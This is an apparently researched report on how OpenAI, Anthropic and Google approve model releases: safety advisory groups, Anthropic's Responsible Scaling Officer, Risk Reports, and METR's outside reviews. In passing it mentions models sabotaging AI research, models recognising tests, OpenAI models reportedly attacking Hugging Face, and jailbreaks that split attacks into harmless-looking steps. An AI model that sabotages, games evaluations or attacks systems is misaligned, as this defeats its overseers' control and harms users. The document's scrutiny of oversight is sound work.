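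Some of the evidence available to those experts was awkward. OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and cautioned that this could weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

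The SAG could still reasonably have concluded that the model fell short of the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. That definition is demanding, because the model must be able to carry out something like a major cyberattack by itself, including deceiving people where necessary. Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage, in short exercises without realistic monitoring, and otherwise found low rates of deception. But the SAG was judging an ability that OpenAI could not measure well, against a requirement that OpenAI was reinterpreting as it launched the model. A reviewer could therefore have approved the release or objected to it, and claimed either way to be following the framework.

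OpenAI announced its interpretation in a note in the system card, where it did not say whether the SAG had reviewed it. The group would review a change to the framework's text. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law lets a company adopt almost any safety plan and change it as needed, so OpenAI could have amended the wording before the launch.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

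### What system cards record of the advisory group's decisions

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card is many thousands of words long and mentions the SAG twice. It says that the SAG and OpenAI's leadership reviewed earlier models and judged them below High, and that the SAG found the new safeguards sufficient. It names no members and gives no date, vote or dissent. It also says that "we" decided to treat the model as High, where "we" might mean the SAG, the chief executive or both.

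Some earlier cards are even briefer about such conclusions. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card, from November 2025, states that the model "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity", but does not attribute this judgement to the SAG. It also predicts that other models will soon reach that level, which happened within three months.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI explains at length why it could not rule out High capability, giving scores and the limits of each test. It explains why the safeguards were good enough in only a short paragraph, followed by a candid list of remaining risks, such as criminals gaining trusted access or splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI does not estimate how likely any of these risks is, or say how much worse the results would have had to be for the SAG to refuse.

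The card doesn't list any conditions that the SAG attached to its finding, either. OpenAI did limit the launch by requiring frequent users of the riskier cyber functions to verify their identity and by delaying API access. The SAG may have insisted on these limits, or staff may have proposed them before the group met. It's also unclear whether the SAG required OpenAI's promise to fix the six jailbreaks. If the SAG had made the fixes a condition and OpenAI had published a deadline, outsiders could have checked whether the company met it.

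## What does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly decide whether the company has assessed a model's dangers well enough and whether to release the model. On paper, the RSO has more power over a launch than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which mostly gives advice. But both people known to have held the post were co-founders and senior executives of the company whose models they approved.

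Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, establishes the post. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, made large changes in October 2024 (version 2.0) and rewrote the policy in February 2026 (version 3.0). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

### The duties of the office

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure that the work the policy requires has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of violations, proposes changes to the policy, and makes judgement calls about its meaning.

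Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let the RSO or the chief executive decide how to interpret wording that was unintentionally ambiguous. The company would then try to clarify the wording in the next update. This meant that the person who approved a model could also decide what the policy required of it. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex was about this kind of ambiguous wording.

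The RSO and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

Reports of non-compliance originally went to the RSO, and Anthropic promised that staff could take complaints about the RSO's conduct to the board. Since version 3.0, staff have also been able to report to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic (2026) also published a policy in March that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

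After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some specified tests without updating the policy, and run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months and stopped requiring a precise margin. Both changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests are often poor, but they also show how easily the people who apply the policy can relax a requirement after missing it.

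### Who has held the post

Sam McCandlish, then Anthropic's chief technology officer, was RSO during the policy's first year. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024.

The policy does not name the officer, so it is unclear who holds the post in November 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, April 2026) listed the "CSO" among those with a veto under the new version, which suggests that Kaplan was still the RSO then. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes a 5 November post in which McCandlish wrote that he led "much of our safety work". He promised a report that would cover where Anthropic stood in relation to the RSP. That sounds like the RSO's work, but he did not use the title.

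### How a decision went under version 2

Version 2 required staff to show that a model was safely below the capability thresholds. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed one. The policy also required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested one, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment, and the RSO could order one at any time.

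Staff had to make a case in four parts. They identified the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and tested whether the model had the necessary skills. They tried to draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could, using a version of the model without safety training. Finally, they estimated how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

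The results went into a Capability Report, along with a recommendation on whether to deploy the model. The chief executive and the RSO then made "the ultimate determination" on whether the model was far enough below the thresholds, and decided any questions about its release. Anthropic also asked staff and outside experts for comments, but generally only to improve later assessments. On high-stakes questions, the two executives would "likely" seek comments before deciding.

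If the case failed, Anthropic had to apply its "ASL-3" safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and most other non-state attackers. Staff described the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, and the same two executives decided whether they met the standard. If the safeguards weren't ready, the executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Failing that, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model, or to delete its weights if it could not secure them. It also promised to pause training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

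The board and the Trust received the decision, the report and any feedback before Anthropic went ahead, but Anthropic didn't need approval from either. The policy set no minimum notice, so Anthropic could have informed them on the morning of the launch. Under the first version of the RSP, the board also approved the tests in advance. Anthropic removed that step in version 2.0 because its most accurate tests changed too often.

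The policy does not cover a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. It gives the decision to both of them, so the natural reading is that either can block a release. If so, the RSO can stop the chief executive without going to the board, which nobody on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do. But the veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace an RSO who uses it, and the policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, how long the officer serves, or who can remove them.

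### What version 3 changed

Since version 3.0, the main document the RSO approves has been the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and some used only internally. It assesses the overall risk and explains whether, and why, Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Staff draft the report and collect feedback. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve any plans that depend on it.

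The board and the Trust now receive the report "promptly" after the two executives approve it. Risk Reports do not accompany every launch. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, and the RSO must still approve the release. But the policy no longer requires anyone to tell the directors first, as version 2 did. They may well know anyway, and the Trust receives regular briefings on training and test results.

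| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety decisions | CEO and RSO decide; board and Trust hear before Anthropic goes ahead | CEO and RSO decide; board and Trust receive the approved Risk Report |
| Going ahead because competitors pose similar risks | Board approves weaker safeguards as a policy change, after consulting the Trust | Board and Trust must both approve the Risk Report |
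| Outside review | No formal role for the board or Trust | Trust can require a review and must approve the reviewers; board gives its views |
| Changes to the policy | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Board approves, after consulting the Trust |

The second row is the only case in which the Trust can veto Anthropic's plans. Suppose Anthropic concluded that AI systems like its own were creating a high risk of catastrophe, but argued that withdrawing Claude would achieve little because competitors' models were just as dangerous. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the directors and trustees must explicitly approve the report. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major. Since the chief executive and the RSO approve the report, they probably make that judgement first and so can influence whether anyone else must approve it.

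Some later edits reduced internal scrutiny. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised that "separate internal reviewers" would look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. By version 3.4, it promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from people close to the report's writers. Version 3.4 also guarantees the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic explained that, as the company grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred is still a lot of readers, and any of them could object if the public version was misleading.

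### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

Anthropic must arrange an outside review whenever the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not properly assess its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic defines as either replacing all its research staff at a competitive cost or contributing to a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Broadly, to meet the second test, progress must be twice as fast as before, automation must be a plausible major cause, and further acceleration must be likely.

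Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold in November 2026, just before it sold shares to the public. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo, the company warned in a stock-market filing of 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold. By 10 November, it treated the threshold as met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) also describes the filing's wording changing from "may imminently meet" to "has met". Between those dates, METR published a study, based on internal data and interviews, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. It is not publicly known whether this study prompted the change, or whether the RSO decided that the threshold had been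 met.

The first condition appears to have been met, so the next heavily redacted Risk Report should need an outside review. The reviewers receive a nearly complete copy within a week of the board and the Trust receiving the report. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may disagree with the company as long as they do not reveal confidential information. This is a much better check than asking a friendly expert for comments, but the review can begin after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report.

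### The dropped pledge to pause

Version 2.2 described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay development or release as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It promises the same if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other situations it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it does not have to.

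Anthropic's main argument is that one company cannot make the industry safe by stopping. It says that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and those who paused will lose their ability to do useful safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to adopt very costly protections or even to pause.

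The pledge was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had reserved the right, in a footnote to version 2.2, to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund were less concerned than others about the change, partly for this reason and partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They thought dropping the pledge made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, but they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, although Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework".

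thezvi was less forgiving. Anthropic deserved credit for admitting the change in advance, he argued, but people had relied on its promises when making important decisions, and breaking them would make future agreements between developers harder. He also pointed out that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode made a similar criticism in October 2026, and that Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, but it does not answer the objection that the policy no longer requires them. Amodei himself distinguishes between being willing and being required in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the danger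 of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

This is the most important change in version 3.0 for the RSO. An officer who thinks a model is too dangerous can still refuse to approve it. Under version 2, the officer could also point to a rule that required Anthropic to stop. Now the officer will usually have to persuade Amodei that stopping is wise, even if a competitor is about to release something similar.

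### An executive who approves his own company's models

There are good reasons to give this job to a senior scientist inside the company. Kaplan and McCandlish both worked on the 2020 research on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Either is much better placed than most directors to notice a badly designed test or a result that doesn't fit the trend. An executive can also move staff and money to a safeguard that isn't ready, which an outside reviewer cannot.

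One person is also easier to hold responsible than a committee. OpenAI's system cards attribute decisions to a group without listing its members or their votes, so no individual has to defend those decisions. If an approval at Anthropic turns out to be a mistake, the RSO and the chief executive are clearly answerable. But this accountability depends on the public knowing who the RSO is, and Anthropic could easily put the name in the policy and in each Risk Report.

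The RSO's independence depends almost entirely on the officer's character. A chief science officer has helped to build the models he reviews, and a founder stands to gain if those models sell. As RSO, he also helps to write the rules, interprets them, and receives complaints that someone has broken them. An honest person can do all of this well, but even an honest person tends to find the evidence for a launch convincing after working towards it for a year.

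Anthropic guards against this danger when it chooses external reviewers. Its policy bars them from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there, and the company avoids reviewers whose success depends entirely on companies like itself. No founder could meet this standard. Anthropic's argument about the old thresholds also supports the critics, because the two executives who made the decision were among the people with an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed.

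The November finding may be weak evidence that executives can reach an inconvenient conclusion days before a share sale, because a company that has automated much of its research could plausibly attract investors as well as alarm them. According to Techkoll, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, alleges without proof that Anthropic's leaders privately tell potential investors that AI capable of building itself is the company's competitive advantage.

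Anthropic could keep most of the benefits of the present arrangement and reduce the conflict by appointing an RSO with technical expertise but no responsibility for research or products. The board or the Trust, rather than the chief executive, could then appoint and dismiss the officer. The officer would still be an employee, and might still own shares, but would have less reason to fear being dismissed for refusing a launch.

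### What the Trust can do

The trustees cannot stop an ordinary release, and the policy gives them no power to remove the RSO. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave them their strongest power, the right to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. They can demand one even if the report covers no highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted very little. The reviewers also need the trustees' approval, so the executives can't choose a sympathetic firm on their own.

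If a review went badly, the trustees could publicise their concerns, subject to any duty of confidentiality, or press the board to act. The board can presumably overrule or dismiss the chief executive, as boards usually can, and the Trust elects some of the directors. But replacing directors takes time, and those the Trust elects do not have to follow its wishes. The Trust can also object to a change in the RSP, although the board only has to consult it.

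These powers are more useful for influencing future models than the one that caused concern. By the time the trustees have read an approved report, chosen reviewers and waited 30 days for comments, customers may have been using the model for months. Anthropic wants to work towards completing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this. The trustees would then have an independent opinion to compare with the executives'. But a review could affect the launch only if it finished before the RSO and the chief executive made their decision.

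## How closely do Anthropic's published sign-offs examine the evidence?

Anthropic has published a good deal about what its staff found when they tested its models, but much less about how the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive weighed those findings. The closest scrutiny on the public record is in written reviews of the company's arguments by an internal team and by METR, an outside nonprofit. In May 2026 METR concluded that part of an official Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion.

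### Claude Opus 4: strict safeguards and an open question

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before determining whether the model needed them. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compares this help with what the same person could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make, so staff rely on proxy tasks and on experts who try to extract dangerous help.

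Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) outlines the company's evidence. Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the proxy tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. It behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, improved less and did not approach the threshold.

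These results put Opus 4 closer to the threshold than Sonnet 3.7 had been. It was harder to tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because a better score on a proxy task doesn't show whether a beginner would get past the steps where such projects usually fail. Anthropic wrote that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. It was still assessing Opus 4 at launch, and kept the option of returning it to the weaker safeguards.

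Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, so it was a little generous to describe the decision as erring on the side of caution. But it had prepared early. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. This took some pressure off the testers, who could leave a hard question unanswered without delaying the launch or guessing. OpenAI's staff, by comparison, had a week to test GPT-4o before a fixed date.

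The more important sign-off was therefore the finding that the safeguards were good enough. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold includes three other kinds of weapon. In a separate safeguards report, Anthropic said the most worrying attack was a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. Before the launch, it offered rewards to outsiders who could find one that worked on Sonnet 3.7 with the classifiers in place. They and other testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had identified effective fixes for them.

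The evidence on security against theft looks more like a completed checklist. Anthropic listed each requirement beside the measures that met it, from honeypots to physical locks, as part of a programme with more than 100 new controls. In its policy, Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. It had to plan audits but did not have to complete them, though outside auditors had already examined the initial design and made important suggestions. Anthropic acknowledged that its remaining tasks included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". A thorough reviewer would have wanted to know how many exceptions there were and whether any gave access to the model's weights.

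Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4, and announced that it had. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited the October 2024 revision. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy does define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. It does, so staff had thresholds to measure the model against. But in March 2025 the company had dropped its promise to prepare the next level's tests in advance. If it had published those tests, outsiders could have seen beforehand which results would count as a failure.

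Staff prepared the evidence and recommendations behind all these findings for Dario Amodei and the RSO, who was then Jared Kaplan. Kaplan clearly knew the main result and understood the danger. *Obsolete* quotes him telling TIME on launch day that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". It is not publicly known whether he read the testers' transcripts, questioned a score or sent a report back.

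### A security standard changed eight days before launch

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. The standard concerns theft of the model's weights, which would let a thief run the model without any classifiers. The previous version explicitly excluded only one group of Anthropic's own staff, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", from the attackers the company had to guard against. Version 2.2 also excluded any employee who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access.

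Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued in the policy's changelog that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that relatively few employees could steal the weights. It worried mainly that models that automate research would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

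The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but a single thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. The argument about employees depends on how many of them the exclusion covers, and the policy does not define which systems count as processing weights. The exclusion might cover anywhere from a few dozen engineers, on a narrow reading, to most of the research staff, on a broad one.

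Anthropic had other defences against theft by its own employees. Access to the weights required a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, so an employee acting alone would have had to fool or recruit a colleague. The company also said it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. The change allowed the RSO to approve Opus 4's security without first concluding that these defences would work.

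The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old wording. The change could also have an innocent explanation, such as a late check showing that the old text demanded more than anyone had intended. If the executives decided before 14 May that they could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, the old standard applied first. Anthropic's report on the safeguards does not give the date of that decision.

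The changelog is Anthropic's main public explanation of this change. In an exchange with Obsolete about a different issue, the definition of ASL-4, an Anthropic spokesperson rejected the idea that the policy "can be updated at any time" and pointed to the process for changing it, which requires the board's approval. Board approval is a real constraint, and Anthropic's public record of changes let critics spot this change. But under the same process, Amodei and Kaplan would have proposed the easier standard and then decided whether Opus 4 met it. Anthropic could avoid this conflict by applying a relaxed standard only to models that it starts testing after the change.

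### The sabotage report and its two reviews

A model could also cause harm without a human attacker, by working against the people who use it. Anthropic calls this sabotage risk and wrote a report on it in the summer of 2025, partly as practice. Its policy at the time required an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic (2025) described the report as a pilot of the evidence and argument such a case would need. The company had determined that Opus 4 was below that threshold, so the report was not "load-bearing", meaning no decision under the policy depended on it.

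An affirmative case identifies the most pressing ways a model with bad goals could do damage and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the policy, the case was expected to cover what the model can do, how well its goals match its developer's, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would contain it. Reviewers can challenge each part separately, for example by asking whether a model behaved well in a test because it recognised the test.

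According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was "very low but not negligible". The company also argued that this assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. This makes the reasoning more important, because a mistake in it could carry over to models that did not exist when the team wrote the report.

Anthropic asked for two reviews, one from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one from METR. In its full review, METR (2025) listed unpublished material that the company had shared:

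- the complete report, without redactions;
- an unredacted draft of the internal team's review;
- sample data from tests of the Claude 4 models' alignment, meaning whether their behaviour matches what their developers want;
- the internal evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy.

METR could therefore compare its own doubts with those of Anthropic's staff, who knew the systems better but were less independent. It could also examine the evidence for a finding that Anthropic had already relied on. But Anthropic supplied all this material, and the reliability of a sample of test data depends on how it was chosen, so a company that wanted to mislead METR probably could have.

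Both reviewers raised concerns, and the report's core team answered them when Anthropic published the reviews. According to Anthropic, the team:

- largely agreed with the two reviews;
- did not endorse every concern in them;
- saw many ways to improve both the report and the company's safeguards, and described some of them in an appendix;
- thought that more discussion and time could have resolved some of the disagreements, which involved both empirical and conceptual questions.

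The team published anyway because it considered the subject timely and did not want to wait for a consensus. This was good for outsiders, who could not have told whether anyone had pushed back if the authors and reviewers had negotiated until all three documents reached the same conclusion. The exchange is the clearest public evidence that people with access to Anthropic's unpublished material have tested one of its safety arguments.

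It was also easy to be open on this occasion. The team stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October, five months after Opus 4 launched, so even a damning review could not have delayed the release. No decision under the policy required the RSO to approve the report either. The exchange therefore provides little evidence about how he handles criticism when a launch depends on the answer.

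### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the research threshold for which the pilot report was practice. Under Version 2.2, staff could easily rule this out if a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, because such a model was nowhere near replacing a researcher. Once a model can do most of these tasks, the test can no longer rule out the threshold, and someone has to judge directly whether the model has reached it.

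Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. In a note of 10 February, however, the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it, and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had given similar warnings in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

One of those subjective assessments was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. Employees who work with Claude every day are sensible people to ask, because they know which tasks it handles badly and may notice weaknesses that a standard test misses. They also know what an entry-level researcher at the company does, which few outsiders could describe accurately.

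However, a survey measures what people believe about the model, and people can misjudge how much a tool does for them. Employees may also know that a "yes" would create extra work or trouble for a launch that their colleagues want. The threshold's wording also makes "no" more likely, because a model has to "fully automate" the job, and a respondent could point to a single remaining weakness even if the model did nearly everything else. Outsiders also can't repeat the survey the way they could repeat a published test.

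Anthropic could get firmer evidence by giving Claude and new researchers the same few weeks of real assignments and asking senior staff to grade the results without knowing who produced them. The Responsible Scaling Officer could then examine those results as well as his colleagues' opinions. The test would be slow and expensive, and it would still leave out parts of the job, such as noticing which problem is worth working on.

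Anthropic did not rely on the finding alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. Anthropic already had the security in place, and its sabotage report resembled the affirmative case. The best defence of basing the finding on such soft evidence is therefore that a mistake would have changed less than it might seem.

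Anthropic planned to publish the sabotage report shortly after the launch, so outside readers could not have influenced the launch. Anthropic removed passages that it thought could help people misuse the model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It let the Stress-Testing team and technical employees more broadly read the removed text, so a fair number of people could have noticed a misleading cut.

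METR reviewed the report again and this time also examined the redactions. In its review of the text dated 11 February, METR (2026) judged them against four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report and shared a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review. For a second version, dated 3 March, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public text. METR also used its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete, so it did not depend entirely on Anthropic's evidence.

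On 12 March, METR (2026) published both reviews and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. The text was evidently still changing while METR reviewed it, and METR's questions may have prompted some of the changes, but customers had already been using the model for weeks.

On 24 February, two weeks after announcing its finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the threshold. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 removed the threshold about entry-level researchers and kept only the higher one, about a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic also stopped promising an affirmative case, although it recommended that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" about the risk at that threshold.

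This change is defensible, because a threshold that nobody can measure is a poor trigger for important decisions. But it also meant that Anthropic no longer had to answer the question it was finding hard. In April, Anthropic clarified that the new threshold refers to the pace of AI progress as a whole, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it. Staff can estimate how much Claude speeds up their own work, but they are less able to judge how much faster the whole field is moving, so future surveys will be even weaker evidence.

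### What METR concluded about the February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a section on the danger that AI could automate research and development in any field, including fields where rapid progress might be catastrophic. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk of this kind from Opus 4.6, or from any of its less capable models, was very low.

METR (2026) published its review of that section on 8 May 2026 and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen unpublished material supplied for the review and some from an earlier one, so its objection was informed by more than the public text. It is also not hostile to the general approach, since it introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023.

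METR published two versions of this review and advised readers to use the original, which assessed the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026). The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reached the same conclusion, so any changes in the meantime had not fixed the argument.

METR was judging the argument, and Opus 4.6 may well have posed very little risk of this kind even if the argument was poorly supported. But version 3.0 makes the chief executive and the RSO responsible for deciding whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate, and a qualified reviewer found an important part of this one inadequate. The two executives may have known things that staff left out of the report. They may have accepted a lower standard of proof, perhaps because the conclusion seemed obviously right to them. Or they may have missed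 the gaps that METR found. Their reasons for approving the section would show which of these happened, and would be more useful to outsiders than another signature.

Anthropic deserves credit for inviting this criticism. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 required outside review only under narrow conditions, and Anthropic had not declared that Opus 4.6 met them. The company therefore apparently chose to give METR access. METR's conclusion also suggests that access to Anthropic's private material did not make it an uncritical reviewer. But the conclusion came more than two months after the report, when the next report could be nearly due. Its practical effect depends on whether the RSO refuses to approve a later report that has the same weaknesses.

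### Late tests and other lapses

Anthropic found the lapses in its policy's first year by reviewing its own compliance, and disclosed them in October 2024. The details show which kinds of failure are easy to detect:

| What the policy called for | What happened | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Staff finished one round three days late | Compare two dates |
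| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Staff used different tasks, which Anthropic thought better, without updating the policy | Compare the policy with the list of tests |
| Serious attempts to draw out a model's abilities | Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers | Read the test methods, with some expertise |
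| A margin of safety equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale | In one field, staff had not designed the tests to establish the margin | Judge whether the tests could give enough warning |

The three-day delay is probably the least important lapse. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the extra time had produced better tests. The missing techniques matter more, because a model that performs badly in a weak test may look safer than it is. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, but it relied partly on the judgement of people who had run the tests.

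Staff had disclosed the missing techniques in an internal Capability Report, which is good evidence that they were honest about the limits of their work. Somebody still had to decide whether the finding could stand despite those limits. Anyone who read the report closely could have known about the problem, including Sam McCandlish, the RSO for most of that year. It is unclear whether he read those passages, or whether he asked staff to repeat the tests and they persuaded him that it was unnecessary.

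The company concluded from the lapses that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. But flexibility makes compliance harder to check. It is easy to check whether a test was three days late, while deciding whether staff made a "compelling case" that a model was safe requires much of the expertise and evidence that they had. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to commission an outside compliance review roughly once a year. The review was to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that staff had written a Capability Report and sent it to the right people without assessing whether its argument was sound.

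Version 3.0 kept the annual review and added a roadmap of safety goals, which the company sets and grades itself. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of them. One was to launch some ambitious research projects, and the other was to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are worthwhile, but a company can meet them just by starting projects and finishing a report. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects, which should make it easier to judge what the projects achieve.

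## Who approves releases at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon?

At Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, a body called the Launch Review forum approves new models. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance make the final decision or delegate it. Neither company's main safety framework names the people who make these decisions. The evidence below covers these two companies in detail, but covers Meta only through the safety documentation of one model. It does not show who approves releases at Meta, xAI or Amazon, though those companies may have reviewers.

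### Four bodies at Google

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI, the company's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". Google separately reviews applications built on those models, so a model and the product that contains it may each need approval. The report's description of the forum does not identify its chair or members, or explain how they settle disagreements.

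Google has disclosed more about two advisory bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council assesses research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which works with the first council on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. The web page that names these three people is undated, so some may have changed jobs.

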